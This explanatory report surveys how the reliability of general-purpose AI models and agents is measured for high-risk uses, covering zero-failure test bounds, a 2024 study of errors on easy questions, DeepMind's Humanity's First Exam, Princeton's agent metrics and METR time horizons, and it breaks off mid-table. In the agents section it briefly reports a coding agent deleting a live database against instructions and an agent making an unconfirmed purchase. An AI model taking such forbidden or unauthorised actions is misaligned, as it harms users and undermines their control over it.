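# Reliability requirements for high-risk uses of general-purpose AI: predicting failures and detecting errors in advance

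## What reliability means for a general-purpose model in a high-risk use

A general-purpose model is an AI model, such as a large language model, that can do many kinds of tasks and has no single intended use. Businesses, hospitals and public offices have begun to adopt these models for high-risk uses, where an error can seriously harm someone's health, safety, livelihood or rights. A model may solve a doctoral-level mathematics problem and then get an easy sum wrong, so the people who depend on it cannot easily tell which answers to trust.

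*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024), published in Nature, found that newer models still erred on questions people consider easy. In a September 2024 press release about the paper, AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, Wout Schellaert, a researcher at the Valencian Research Institute for Artificial Intelligence, said that for high-risk applications, "predicting the performance of language models and detecting their errors is paramount". Prediction and detection are different tasks, but both require first defining what counts as a failure, and in what kind of use.

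### The parts of a reliability claim

Engineers developed most of the vocabulary of reliability decades ago to assess ordinary software. They define reliability as the probability that a system will do what its users require, without failure, over a stated amount of future use under stated conditions. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) argues that this concept needs no change for language models, though it is much harder to apply to them. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, including Zhao, 2025) defines reliability as the probability that a model completes a given number of future tasks without a failure.

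Zhao uses the example of an invented customer-support assistant. It reads a summary of the customer's account and the company's policy documents, answers questions about bills, and can recommend passing the case to a person, but it cannot change an account. The required service is to settle a billing dispute or hand it over properly. The unit of use is one conversation, which starts with the customer's request and ends when the customer gets an answer, is handed over to a person, gives up, or reaches the limit on turns. An assessor could count single responses or hours of service instead, but the resulting figure would mean something different.

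Then someone has to define failure and grade it by severity. Wrong advice about a bill, a leak of private account details or a false report that the dispute is over is more serious than an awkward phrase, and Zhao's claim covers only serious failures. The definition also has to specify whether handing a case to a person counts as a failure. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, count abstention (declining to answer, or passing the case to a person, when the risk of error is too high) as a success if the system has detected that its reasoning lacks support. A company that pays for every handover might disagree. These choices change the measured failure rate, so *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports it under three definitions, from one that counts only harmful responses to a broad one that includes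 gibberish.

The operational profile is the set of tasks and conditions that a system will meet in use, with how often each occurs. The oracle is the procedure that decides whether a given output counts as a failure: a written rule, an expert reviewer, or another language model acting as judge. In the simplest case, where the system always responds to a request in the same way and the oracle is always right, the parts combine into one sum:

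probability of failure = sum over all requests x of P(x) × O(x)

Here P(x) is the share of requests that are x, and O(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 otherwise. Customers with different habits have different P(x), so the same software can be more reliable for one group than for another. Zhao calls reliability user-specific in this sense.

Reliability is also distinct from safety. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that a system may fail rarely and still be unsafe if those failures are catastrophic, or fail often without doing harm. In a high-risk use, the severity grade of failures therefore matters as much as their number.

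### Why a benchmark score is not a reliability claim

People usually compare general-purpose models by their benchmark scores, which are the share of a fixed set of test questions that each model answers correctly. A score of 95% does not mean that a model will fail 5% of the time in a high-risk use.

E. N. Adams's 1984 study of nine large IBM software products is the classic example of why this kind of inference is risky. About a third of the faults were so obscure that each caused a failure, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years. Zhao calculates that removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 100/5,000, or 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2, ten times as much. Few data sets allow this calculation, because most fault records leave out how much people used the software. Jones (2020), in *What do we know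 about software reliability?*, points out that IBM had usage figures because it charged by machine use.

Testers distinguish debug testing, where they look for faults and favour hard or suspicious cases, from acceptance testing, where they treat the system as if it were already in service. Zhao compares the first to driving practice and the second to the driving test. A benchmark of difficult problems is closer to debug testing, so a model could gain ten points on it without its users encountering errors any less often.

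Benchmark scores can also be misread when the questions are typical of their kind. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the set) from generalized accuracy (performance across the wider population of similar questions). Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Even generalized accuracy doesn't measure performance on the questions that a particular clinic or benefits office will receive.

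An experiment by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, shows how much a model's success rate can depend on the mix of tasks. GPT-4o scored 90.9% on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, and 55.2% on RACE-H, a set of high-school reading-comprehension questions. The researchers varied only the assumed share of RACE-H questions in use, from 10% to 51.7% to 90%. Weighting the raw scores by those shares gives success rates of about 87%, 72% and 59%. The chance of completing ten tasks in a row without failure falls from about 26% at the lowest share to 0.5% at the highest. Over the same range, the success rate of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 90% and 84% on the two sets, falls only from about 89% to 85% per task. The mixes were illustrative and nobody had measured them in real use, but a buyer who saw only an average would miss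 how much the mix matters.

### Three things one may want to know in advance

Schellaert's demand covers three needs. A regulator or buyer deciding whether to allow a system needs to know its overall failure rate before release. A doctor with a particular case needs to know the chance of success on that case before the system attempts it. Anyone about to act on an answer needs a warning if it is wrong.

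An overall rate gives the doctor little help in judging a particular case. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems that all have the same expected performance, 62.5%. One system's failures depend on how winding the road is and another's on fog, so a passenger who knows the route and the forecast can decide whether to get in. For two of the six, no simple formula fits the failures, so the passenger knows little more than the 62.5% average. Failures can also be predicted before the journey starts by an assessor, a separate model trained to predict whether another model will succeed on a given task.

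Poor consistency limits all such predictions. Consistency is the extent to which a system gives the same result when someone repeats the same task. *Beyond accuracy* tested twelve language models as tools for automating medical assessments, running each model three times. Several models were flawless on one run but failed outright on another, so a test that included only the good run would have ranked them among the best.

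A warning about a finished answer is often a confidence score. Such a score can have good calibration but useless discrimination, or the reverse. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) gives formulas for both properties. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. If a score is well calibrated, answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well the score separates successes from failures. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a random success scores higher than a random failure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

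Suppose a system summarises 100 X-ray reports, gets 80 right, and attaches 80% confidence to every one. It is perfectly calibrated, but the radiologist cannot tell from the scores which 20 summaries to reread. Every pairing of a good summary with a bad one is a tie, which by convention counts as half, so the AUROC is 0.5. Now suppose the system attaches 60% to each correct summary and 50% to each wrong one. Its confidence differs from its actual accuracy at each level by 42 percentage points on average, yet the AUROC is 1, and rereading everything below 55% catches every error. A combined measure can obscure this difference. The Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, is 0.16 in the first case and 0.178 in the second. Lower is better, so the Brier score favours the first set of scores even though only the second identifies the errors.

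### How many tests a claim needs

For the overall failure rate, the basic arithmetic is short. Let p be the probability of failure in one unit of use. The chance of a pass is 1 - p, and the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 - p)^n. The tester looks for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 - p)^n = 0.05, and so p = 1 - 0.05^(1/n)

This value is the zero-failure bound at 95% confidence, the highest failure rate still compatible with a run of tests that showed no failure. The 95% means that if the true rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty such runs would show no failure, not that the system has a 95% probability of being good.

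For small p the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about -3. Medical researchers call this the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* offers it for trials with more than 30 participants and no adverse events. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* favours an expression that allows other confidence levels; for 99%, 0.01 replaces 0.05. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) credits the mathematics to Clopper and Pearson's work of 1934. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the same reasoning to safety tests of AI models. Ruling out a 1% failure rate takes 299 tests without a failure, and after a perfect result on 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.57%. A target of one failure in a billion would take about three billion tests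 without a failure.

Zhao's claim for the support assistant is far more modest. The company should accept the tested version only if, at 95% confidence, serious failures occur in fewer than 2.5% of billing conversations. (The threshold is an illustration, and a loose one: at that rate 10,000 conversations would bring 250 serious failures.) Since 0.975^119 is just under 0.05, 119 conversations with no serious failure suffice. If the plan is to tolerate one failure, the tester needs the chance of seeing at most one, which is

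(1 - p)^n + n × p × (1 - p)^(n - 1)

With p at 0.025 this first drops below 0.05 at n = 188.

The tester must choose one of these plans beforehand. Someone who sees one failure in 119 conversations and then continues to 188 has two chances to pass, and would accept a service with a true failure rate of exactly 2.5% about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. Developers often look at results as they arrive, so *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound that stays valid however often the tester checks it. It bounds a slightly different quantity, the probability that the next run shows a kind of failure that no earlier run has shown.

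A minimum-size test also rejects many good systems. A service with a true failure rate of 1%, well below the 2.5% limit, has only a 30% chance of getting through 119 conversations without a failure. An estimate below the limit is not enough to accept a service either. In Zhao's worked decision, the estimated rate is 1.8% but the upper bound is 2.9%, so the company should not accept the service, even though nobody has shown that the true rate exceeds 2.5%.

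### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The figure of 119 holds only if the test conversations resemble those that customers will have, in the right proportions. A difference between the cases in the test and the cases in use is called distribution shift, and it is likely with language models because people can type anything. Even the way a prompt is written can affect accuracy. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a model from Meta, varied by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. Testers can oversample risky cases and correct for it afterwards with weights, but weights can't correct for leaving out a group of customers entirely.

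Independence is probably the easiest assumption to break without noticing. If forty of the 119 conversations concern the same outage and draw on the same out-of-date policy page, they will tend to pass or fail together, and they provide much less information than forty separate disputes. The whole-run failures in *Beyond accuracy* are an extreme case. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues keep tasks independent by starting a fresh session for each one, but an assistant with a memory does not do this in service. Adding a second model as a checker may help less than it seems to. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model failed together, so multiplying their separate failure rates underestimates the chance that they all fail.

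Test results also depend on the oracle, the judge that decides whether a conversation contains a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that reports no adverse events to check how thoroughly anyone looked for them, and the same advice applies to model tests. Suppose the judge catches 80% of serious failures and misses the rest at random. A 2.5% failure rate then looks like 2%, so ruling out a 2.5% rate takes 149 conversations with no detected failures instead of 119. To make that correction, the tester has to estimate the 80% from cases with trustworthy labels, and human reviewers overlook errors too. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a hypothesis test that compares the failure rate reported by the judge with an adjusted threshold, to limit the risk of certifying an unreliable model.

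Finally, a test result applies only to the version tested. In a typical service, the provider supplies a model or a system built on it and may later update the model, while the deployer puts it to use and may edit the instructions, document store or filters. Zhao cites work by Chen and colleagues that found substantial differences in behaviour between versions of ChatGPT only months apart. Pan and colleagues propose that the deployer document every such change and retest whatever it affects. They also want the evidence presented in a written argument that states which changes would invalidate it. This is a form of assurance case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated setting. If the retesting requirement is applied strictly, a deployer that rewrites its instructions every week must test 119 new conversations every week. That may be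 tolerable for billing disputes, but much less so where a specialist has to judge each case. Zhao suggests light monitoring between fuller rounds of testing as a research direction that still needs validation.

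## Errors on easy questions: a 2024 study and a 2026 test

Retesting a service after every change would cost much less if testers could skip the easy cases, on the assumption that a system that handles hard cases also handles easy ones. People often assume this about one another, so few clients check whether an accountant who can restructure a company can also add up a column of figures. A 2024 Nature study by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues found that the assumption does not hold for language models. In November 2026 Google DeepMind published a test of elementary questions on which the best current models do very well, though none of them gets everything right every time.

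### What the 2024 study found

The models came from three families: OpenAI's GPT series, Meta's LLaMA, and BLOOM, an open-source model from the scientific collaboration BigScience. Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all* reports that the GPT models ranged from the early and fairly primitive GPT-3 ada to GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. The researchers gave the models thousands of questions on arithmetic, anagrams, geography and science, and also asked them to transform information, such as by alphabetizing a list. They ranked the questions by how difficult people perceive them to be, so they could compare where the models failed with where people would expect failures.

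The models' accuracy only partly matched human expectations of difficulty. It fell as the questions got harder, but it did not reach 100% on the easy ones. Researchers quoted in the university's press release about the study said the newest models had improved mainly on hard questions, so the mismatch had grown. In 2022 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had predicted that it might shrink over time.

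The newer models also declined to answer less often. SiliconANGLE's *Study* (2024) reports that GPT-4 answered almost everything. José Hernández-Orallo, who led the project, said this meant "more correct, but also more incorrect" answers. People tend to hold back more as a problem gets harder, but the models did not.

This is a large part of why the study's title calls the newer models less reliable, and whether one agrees depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. In an invented example, an older model gets 40 questions out of 100 right and 20 wrong, and declines the other 40, while a newer one gets 65 right and 35 wrong. The newer model is more accurate, but it has replaced 40 declined answers with 25 right ones and 15 wrong ones. It therefore does more harm overall if a wrong answer is more than 40/15, or about 2.7, times as harmful as a declined one. A wrong answer in a pub quiz probably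 isn't, but a wrong drug dose could easily be a hundred times as harmful.

Rewording a question could also change the answer. The larger, fine-tuned models were generally more stable, but some wordings that worked well on complex tasks produced wrong answers on simple ones. A user who gets a good result from a prompt on a difficult case therefore can't assume that it will work on routine cases.

The researchers then tested whether people would catch the errors by asking volunteers to sort the models' answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant. The volunteers typically accepted between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers as correct, according to Engadget. They sometimes accepted a wrong answer even when they recognised that the question was hard and could say they were unsure.

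Josep Curto of the Open University of Catalonia pointed out in Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024) that the volunteers were not experts in the subjects. It is unclear whether an expert, such as a doctor checking medical advice, would do better. The problem also appeared in experiments described by UC Irvine (2025), in which 301 people worked with multiple-choice and short-answer questions from a standard test of language models. UC Irvine reported a mismatch between how reliable people thought the models were and how reliable they actually were. One likely reason is that chatbots do not normally indicate how likely their answers are to be right.

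The researchers concluded from the results on easy questions and on human checking that there is no "safe zone", meaning a level of difficulty at which the model never errs or people catch every error it makes. Taken literally, this is a very demanding standard, since no finite number of tests can show that a system never errs, and people get easy questions wrong as well. The finding matters in practice because many plans for using these models have the model handle the simple cases alone and a person review the rest, which assumes something close to a safe zone.

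### Whether newer models had already fixed it

By the time Nature published the study in September 2024, more than a year after receiving the manuscript, OpenAI had released o1-preview, a model trained to reason step by step before answering. Pablo Haya Coll, a computational linguist at the Autonomous University of Madrid, manually tested o1-preview on example prompts from the study. He told Science Media Centre Spain that it did significantly better on problems that GPT-4 had failed. Andreas Kaltenbrunner of the Open University of Catalonia added that some of the tasks, such as anagrams and addition, are particularly difficult for language models and that few people use the models for them.

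Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues published dozens of further examples from o1-preview and three other 2024 models. In one, o1-preview unscrambled nineteen letters into "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" (the answer was "yummy"). On some of the hardest questions, the o1 models spent more than 100 seconds before giving a wrong answer, when they could have declined. The researchers rightly call the examples anecdotal, because they picked cases in which a model had failed. The examples show that the failures still happened but can't be used to estimate how often.

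*Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) proposes a measure called the zero-error horizon, which is the largest problem size up to which a model solves every instance correctly. One task is to determine whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even or an odd number of ones. GPT-5.2 got every string of up to four characters right but failed on 11000, so its horizon is 4. Its horizon for multiplication is 126, because it made an error on 127 × 82. Even GPT-5.2-Thinking, the version that reasons at length, failed to determine whether a short string of brackets was balanced.

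A zero-error horizon is in effect a safe zone whose limit has been measured. Measuring it is feasible here because a tester can try all 30 strings of one to four zeros and ones. Nobody can do the same for the letters that a benefits office receives, because there is no complete list of them and no obvious scale of size.

Sensitivity to wording also persisted in models released after 2024. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) took prompts from IFEval, a test of whether models follow instructions, and varied them slightly. GPT-5, the most reliable model in the comparison, still scored 18.3% lower on the varied prompts. Rephrasing alone usually lowered scores less than adding a compatible constraint or slightly changing what the prompt required. Models that scored higher on the original test did not always score higher on the variations. Qwen3-14B,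 an open model from Alibaba, scored lower than the larger Qwen3-32B on the original prompts but higher on the varied ones.

### How Humanity's First Exam works

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) designed Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam* to measure the "reliability floor" of current models, meaning how consistently they manage tasks that most people can do. The test is named after Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. The researchers started with embarrassing errors that users had shared on X and Reddit, sorted them by the elementary skill involved, and wrote new questions for each skill. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

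To be included in the exam, a question had to be simple, relatable and shocking for a leading model to fail, and at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 had to get it wrong at least once in four attempts. The exam has 544 prompts in 136 families, each made up of an original question and three variants. The variants change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic the same (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Each model answered every prompt six times, without web search or the ability to run code.

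The scoring relies on two measures with confusingly similar names. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 - (1 - p)^k

pass^k = p^k

A model that succeeds on 98% of attempts is practically certain to succeed at least once in sixteen attempts, but it succeeds on all sixteen only about 72% of the time (0.98^16 ≈ 0.72). Pass@k, which counts a question as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, is useful to a programmer who can run ten candidate solutions and keep the one that works, but not to a patient who asks about a dose once and can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

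The exam's strict measure, family pass^4, requires four correct answers to each of the four prompts in a family, or sixteen in all. Taking six answers per prompt gives a steadier estimate than taking four, because a scorer can average over all fifteen ways to choose four of the six. If one of the six answers is wrong, ten of the fifteen choices include it, so the prompt passes in only a third of them. The lenient measure, family pass@4, gives credit for at least one success in repeated attempts.

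### What the scores mean

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first among the 18 models. It answered 97.8% of prompts correctly on a single attempt, and scored 100% on the lenient measure and 92.4% on the strict one. The five best models averaged 85.8% on the strict measure. Google's own Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%. All twelve models in the report's main comparison scored at least 98.5% on the lenient measure, so a buyer who saw only those scores would think the models nearly interchangeable.

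Astra's two main scores also indicate how its errors are distributed. If each attempt had an independent 2.2% chance of failing, Astra would get all sixteen right only about 70% of the time. It did so 92.4% of the time, so its errors must be concentrated in a small number of families. This makes failures somewhat easier to predict, because a test can find errors that recur on similar questions, provided it includes that kind of question.

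Errors of visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers, with 31% coming from misjudged positions, directions or paths and 23% from miscounted objects. Part of the reason is that the exam contains many images. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, counts 316 prompts with images (58% of the exam) and 228 with text alone. Even so, if all the perception errors arose on image prompts, the models went wrong on those prompts at least about twice as often as on text prompts.

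Kelly and colleagues found that more reasoning before the answer helped much less with images than with text and symbols. That seems plausible, since a model that has misread the colours of the neon sign can reason at length from the wrong colours.

With text, extra reasoning can improve accuracy a lot, but it has limits. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 puzzles about what is in front of or behind what, each in two logically equivalent versions. Raising reasoning effort from none to low increased accuracy on the original version by 20.6 percentage points. At medium and high effort, the model was nearly perfect on puzzles up to size 1,024. At size 2,048, its accuracy at high effort was 94% on the original version but only 65% on the equivalent one. The largest puzzles were also presented differently, so length may not fully explain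 the errors. A tester who had tried only the original version would have missed most of the failures.

### What changed between 2024 and 2026

The two studies' scores can't be compared directly, because the questions are different and the 2024 study had no pictures. Still, there is a good case that newer models have largely solved the problem. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the exam over the previous six months. Astra gets nearly 98% of the questions right on one attempt, even though the designers kept only original questions that at least one model had got wrong. The human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, according to Faisal, so on that measure Astra already scores higher than the people for whom the questions are supposed to be easy.

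The way DeepMind chose the questions makes the models look worse than they would in everyday use. Five models each tried every candidate question four times, and a question passed the filter if any of the twenty answers was wrong. A question that each model answers correctly 98% of the time has about a one in three chance of passing. Some of the apparent progress since then may also result from this selection, because a question included because of one unlucky answer will tend to look easier when retested.

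Easy questions are a narrow sample of what people ask these models to do. The exam consists of short, single-turn questions with answers that a grader can mark right or wrong, and its designers chose them partly for how absurd a failure would look. A benefits claim may involve a long file, a missing document and a rule with exceptions, so a high or low score on the exam is weak evidence of how a model would handle one. Even if a model passed all 136 families, the zero-failure bound would still allow a failure rate of about 2.2% on further families of the same kind.

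Errors that are rare on single questions can also add up when an AI agent carries out many steps in a row. If each step has an independent 98% chance of success and mistakes cannot be corrected, a 35-step task is more likely to fail than to succeed.

*It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (The Korea Times, 2026) describes a reporter's informal test of several models on 74 questions from South Korea's university entrance exam. The results suggest that some models now decline to answer more often than GPT-4 did. Claude Opus 5.5 answered every question correctly. The free version of ChatGPT answered 32 of the 46 mathematics questions correctly and two incorrectly, and marked the other twelve as unconfirmed. Its success rate was therefore 94% excluding the unconfirmed questions and 70% overall. Perplexity's free version left two questions blank because it could not recover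 a chart and a graph from the files. It gave one wrong answer, which by its own later account it had submitted without a reliable calculation. The test shows little more than that some models decline, because it was a single uncontrolled run with different settings for different models. Its headline scores count correct answers, so they provide little evidence on whether models decline when they should.

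The 2024 findings on human checking are the least outdated, because they concern people as much as models. Humanity's First Exam did not test whether anyone would notice the wrong answers. Better models make fewer errors, but a checker who sees one mistake in fifty answers may well pay less attention than one who sees ten.

The exam will also become harder to use as a measure of progress. DeepMind has kept 432 of the 544 prompts private so that developers cannot train on them, and is offering $50,000 in prizes to people who submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong. Adding these questions keeps the exam from becoming too easy, but models could improve a great deal and still get the same score on a later edition, because DeepMind will have removed the questions they had learned to answer.

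The old finding about safe zones still matters for high-risk uses. A hospital that wants a model to answer routine patient messages unsupervised can't justify this by citing the model's results on difficult diagnoses or how simple the messages look to staff.

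## Princeton's measurements of AI agents

An AI agent can do harm directly because it acts through tools, whereas a model that drafts replies to patients does harm only when someone sends or believes a wrong one. Agents run code, edit files, book flights and change records, often over dozens of steps that nobody reads as they happen. Replit's coding agent deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

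Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University cite both incidents to argue that a success rate leaves out much of what matters about an agent. They imagine two file-management agents that each complete 80% of their tasks. One fails by misnaming folders, which takes seconds to fix, while the other has twice permanently deleted documents from a shared drive. Whether the failures follow a pattern also matters, as with the imaginary self-driving systems. If an agent always solves the same 60% of tasks, its owner can learn to assign it only those, but this is impossible if the agent has a 60% chance of solving each task.

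### Four dimensions and their formulas

The Princeton researchers looked at how aviation, nuclear power, car making and other safety-critical industries assess reliability, and found four recurring concerns: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They defined twelve measures of these, each scored from 0 to 1.

The most important measure of consistency uses only whether each run succeeded:

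outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p - 1)^2

Here p is the share of runs in which the agent solved the task. A task solved in 4 of 5 runs scores (2 × 0.8 - 1)^2 = 0.36, and one solved in 3 of 5 scores 0.04. A task scores 1 if the agent solves it every time or fails it every time, so the score means little without the success rate. Using only five runs also makes an erratic agent look more consistent than it is. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would average 0.2 instead of 0, because five results can't split evenly and are sometimes all the same.

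Other consistency measures compare an agent's actions, their order and their cost across runs. An agent might use 1,000 tokens (the chunks of text that providers charge for) on one run and 50,000 on the next, which makes the agent hard to budget for even if both answers are right.

Robustness is the agent's success rate under changed conditions divided by its normal success rate, capped at 1. If success falls from 80% to 72% when users phrase their requests differently, robustness to phrasing is 0.9. The researchers also calculate robustness to tool failures and to harmless changes in the agent's surroundings, such as a new date format.

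Predictability covers calibration and discrimination, but its combined score is 1 minus the Brier score. This can hide poor discrimination, as it did with the X-ray summaries.

Safety here means keeping within rules, such as checking a caller's identity, and limiting the damage when the agent breaks one:

safety = 1 - (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

The safety score counts low-, medium- and high-severity violations as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The researchers keep it out of their overall reliability score because averaging it with the other measures could hide rare disasters. The safety score has the same weakness on a smaller scale. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a low-severity violation in 4%. Anyone choosing between them would also want the number of high-severity violations.

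None of these scores measures reliability in the strict engineering sense. Rabanser and colleagues regard that as the eventual goal, but argue that agents do not yet have an agreed definition of failure or a fixed operational profile. This is true of agents in general, but a company with a single billing assistant can specify both, so it has less reason to rely on these scores instead.

### Fifteen models over two years

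The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 came later and were not included. The researchers used two sets of tasks, GAIA and Tau-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. Tau-bench simulates customer service, and they used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because others had found errors in the remaining 24.

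Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions, with the randomness setting at zero where the model allowed it. The researchers then reworded each task in five ways, imitating real users' typos and abbreviations, and separately altered data formats and the names of tool settings. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

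Over the 24 months, overall reliability improved only a little, and more slowly than accuracy. The gains were moderate on tau-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order.

The flat trend in consistency is weaker evidence of stagnation than it looks, because consistency can fall as an agent improves. If an agent goes from solving a task 10% of the time to 50%, its outcome consistency on that task falls from 0.64 to 0. Some newer models may score poorly because they sometimes solve tasks that older models always failed. Rabanser and colleagues give a similar explanation for why some models were more consistent on GAIA's hardest questions than on its easier ones.

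Most models handled failing tools almost perfectly, but rewording an instruction still markedly reduced the performance of several, especially on GAIA. The test software made 20% of tool calls fail, with simulated timeouts and server errors, but the test was probably milder than that figure suggests. In the published pseudocode, the software retries each failed call up to three times, with successive recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail only 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so an agent would meet a lasting failure on about 2% of calls.

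Calibration improved noticeably, most in Anthropic's Claude models, although every model was still overconfident on tau-bench. Discrimination did not improve on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors. It rose on tau-bench, but from a very low level. For most models, setting aside the lowest-confidence tasks improved accuracy no more than setting aside tasks at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

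Safety improved most clearly, with recent models breaking far fewer rules on tau-bench. Incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Grave violations were rare, but 26 tasks are too few to estimate their rate precisely. By the zero-failure bound, an agent with no failures on all 26 could still fail on up to 11% of similar tasks. Running each task five times adds little evidence because the runs repeat the same situations.

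The quality of the answer key also affected the results. Almost every agent's predictability looked better on the 26 checked tasks than on the full set of 50. An agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

### Longer work and less coherent errors

The Princeton tests do not show what happens to consistency as an agent's work gets longer. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, studied this by splitting a model's error into two parts:

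error = bias^2 + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same from run to run, and variance is the part that varies. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model always goes wrong in the same way and 1 if its errors have no consistent part.

Suppose an agent's code passes a particular check in 4 of 5 runs. Its error is 0.2, its squared bias is 0.2^2 = 0.04 and its variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so its error-incoherence is 0.16/0.2 = 80%. Its outcome consistency is 1 - 4 × 0.16 = 0.36, which uses the same variance but doesn't divide it by the error. Because of that division, error-incoherence can rise while a model gets better overall.

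The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, generally taking at least 30 samples per question. The tasks included science questions and repairs to real software. On all of them, errors were less coherent when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to need longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. Errors were still less coherent in the longer attempts, although these were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

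Long reasoning may be more a result of the model going off track than a cause of incoherence. Giving a model a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence, which would be odd if long reasoning were itself the problem.

One advantage of incoherent errors in a high-risk use is that someone who runs the task several times will see the answers disagree. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several attempts reduced incoherence. This works for a report or a diagnosis, which can wait until the attempts have been compared, but not for a payment or a deletion, because the first attempt has already changed something.

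### What a 27-hour time horizon implies

The best-known measure of how well agents handle long work is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need, not how long the agent takes. The research organisation METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), estimates time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and finds that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

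Few people would hand a high-risk task to an agent that fails half the time. Working out the horizon at a stricter level requires an assumption about how failures build up during a task. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed the simplest one. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human task time, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success. If T is the 50% horizon, the horizon at success rate q is

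T × ln(q) / ln(0.5)

For q = 0.99, the multiplier is about 1/69. With a 27-hour (1,620-minute) horizon, the agent would reach 99% success only on tasks of up to about 23 minutes.

Ord drew his curve over METR's published results and judged, without a formal test, that it fitted roughly as well as METR's own, better for some models and worse for others. METR's data already gave some sign that success falls off faster than his curve predicts when the required success rate is high. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, while his curve, which assumes a constant chance of failure, predicts about three times.

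Gus Hamilton later fitted a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, k, that lets the chance of failure change as the task goes on. If k is 1, the chance is constant, and if k is below 1, it falls. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, and Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), accepted that this counted against his constant rate. The values clustered around 0.6. For the same 50% horizon, a lower k means better results on very long tasks and worse results on short ones. The horizon becomes

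T × (ln(q) / ln(0.5))^(1/k)

Applied to 27 hours, the two assumptions give very different answers:

| Required success rate | Constant chance of failure | Weibull curve, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
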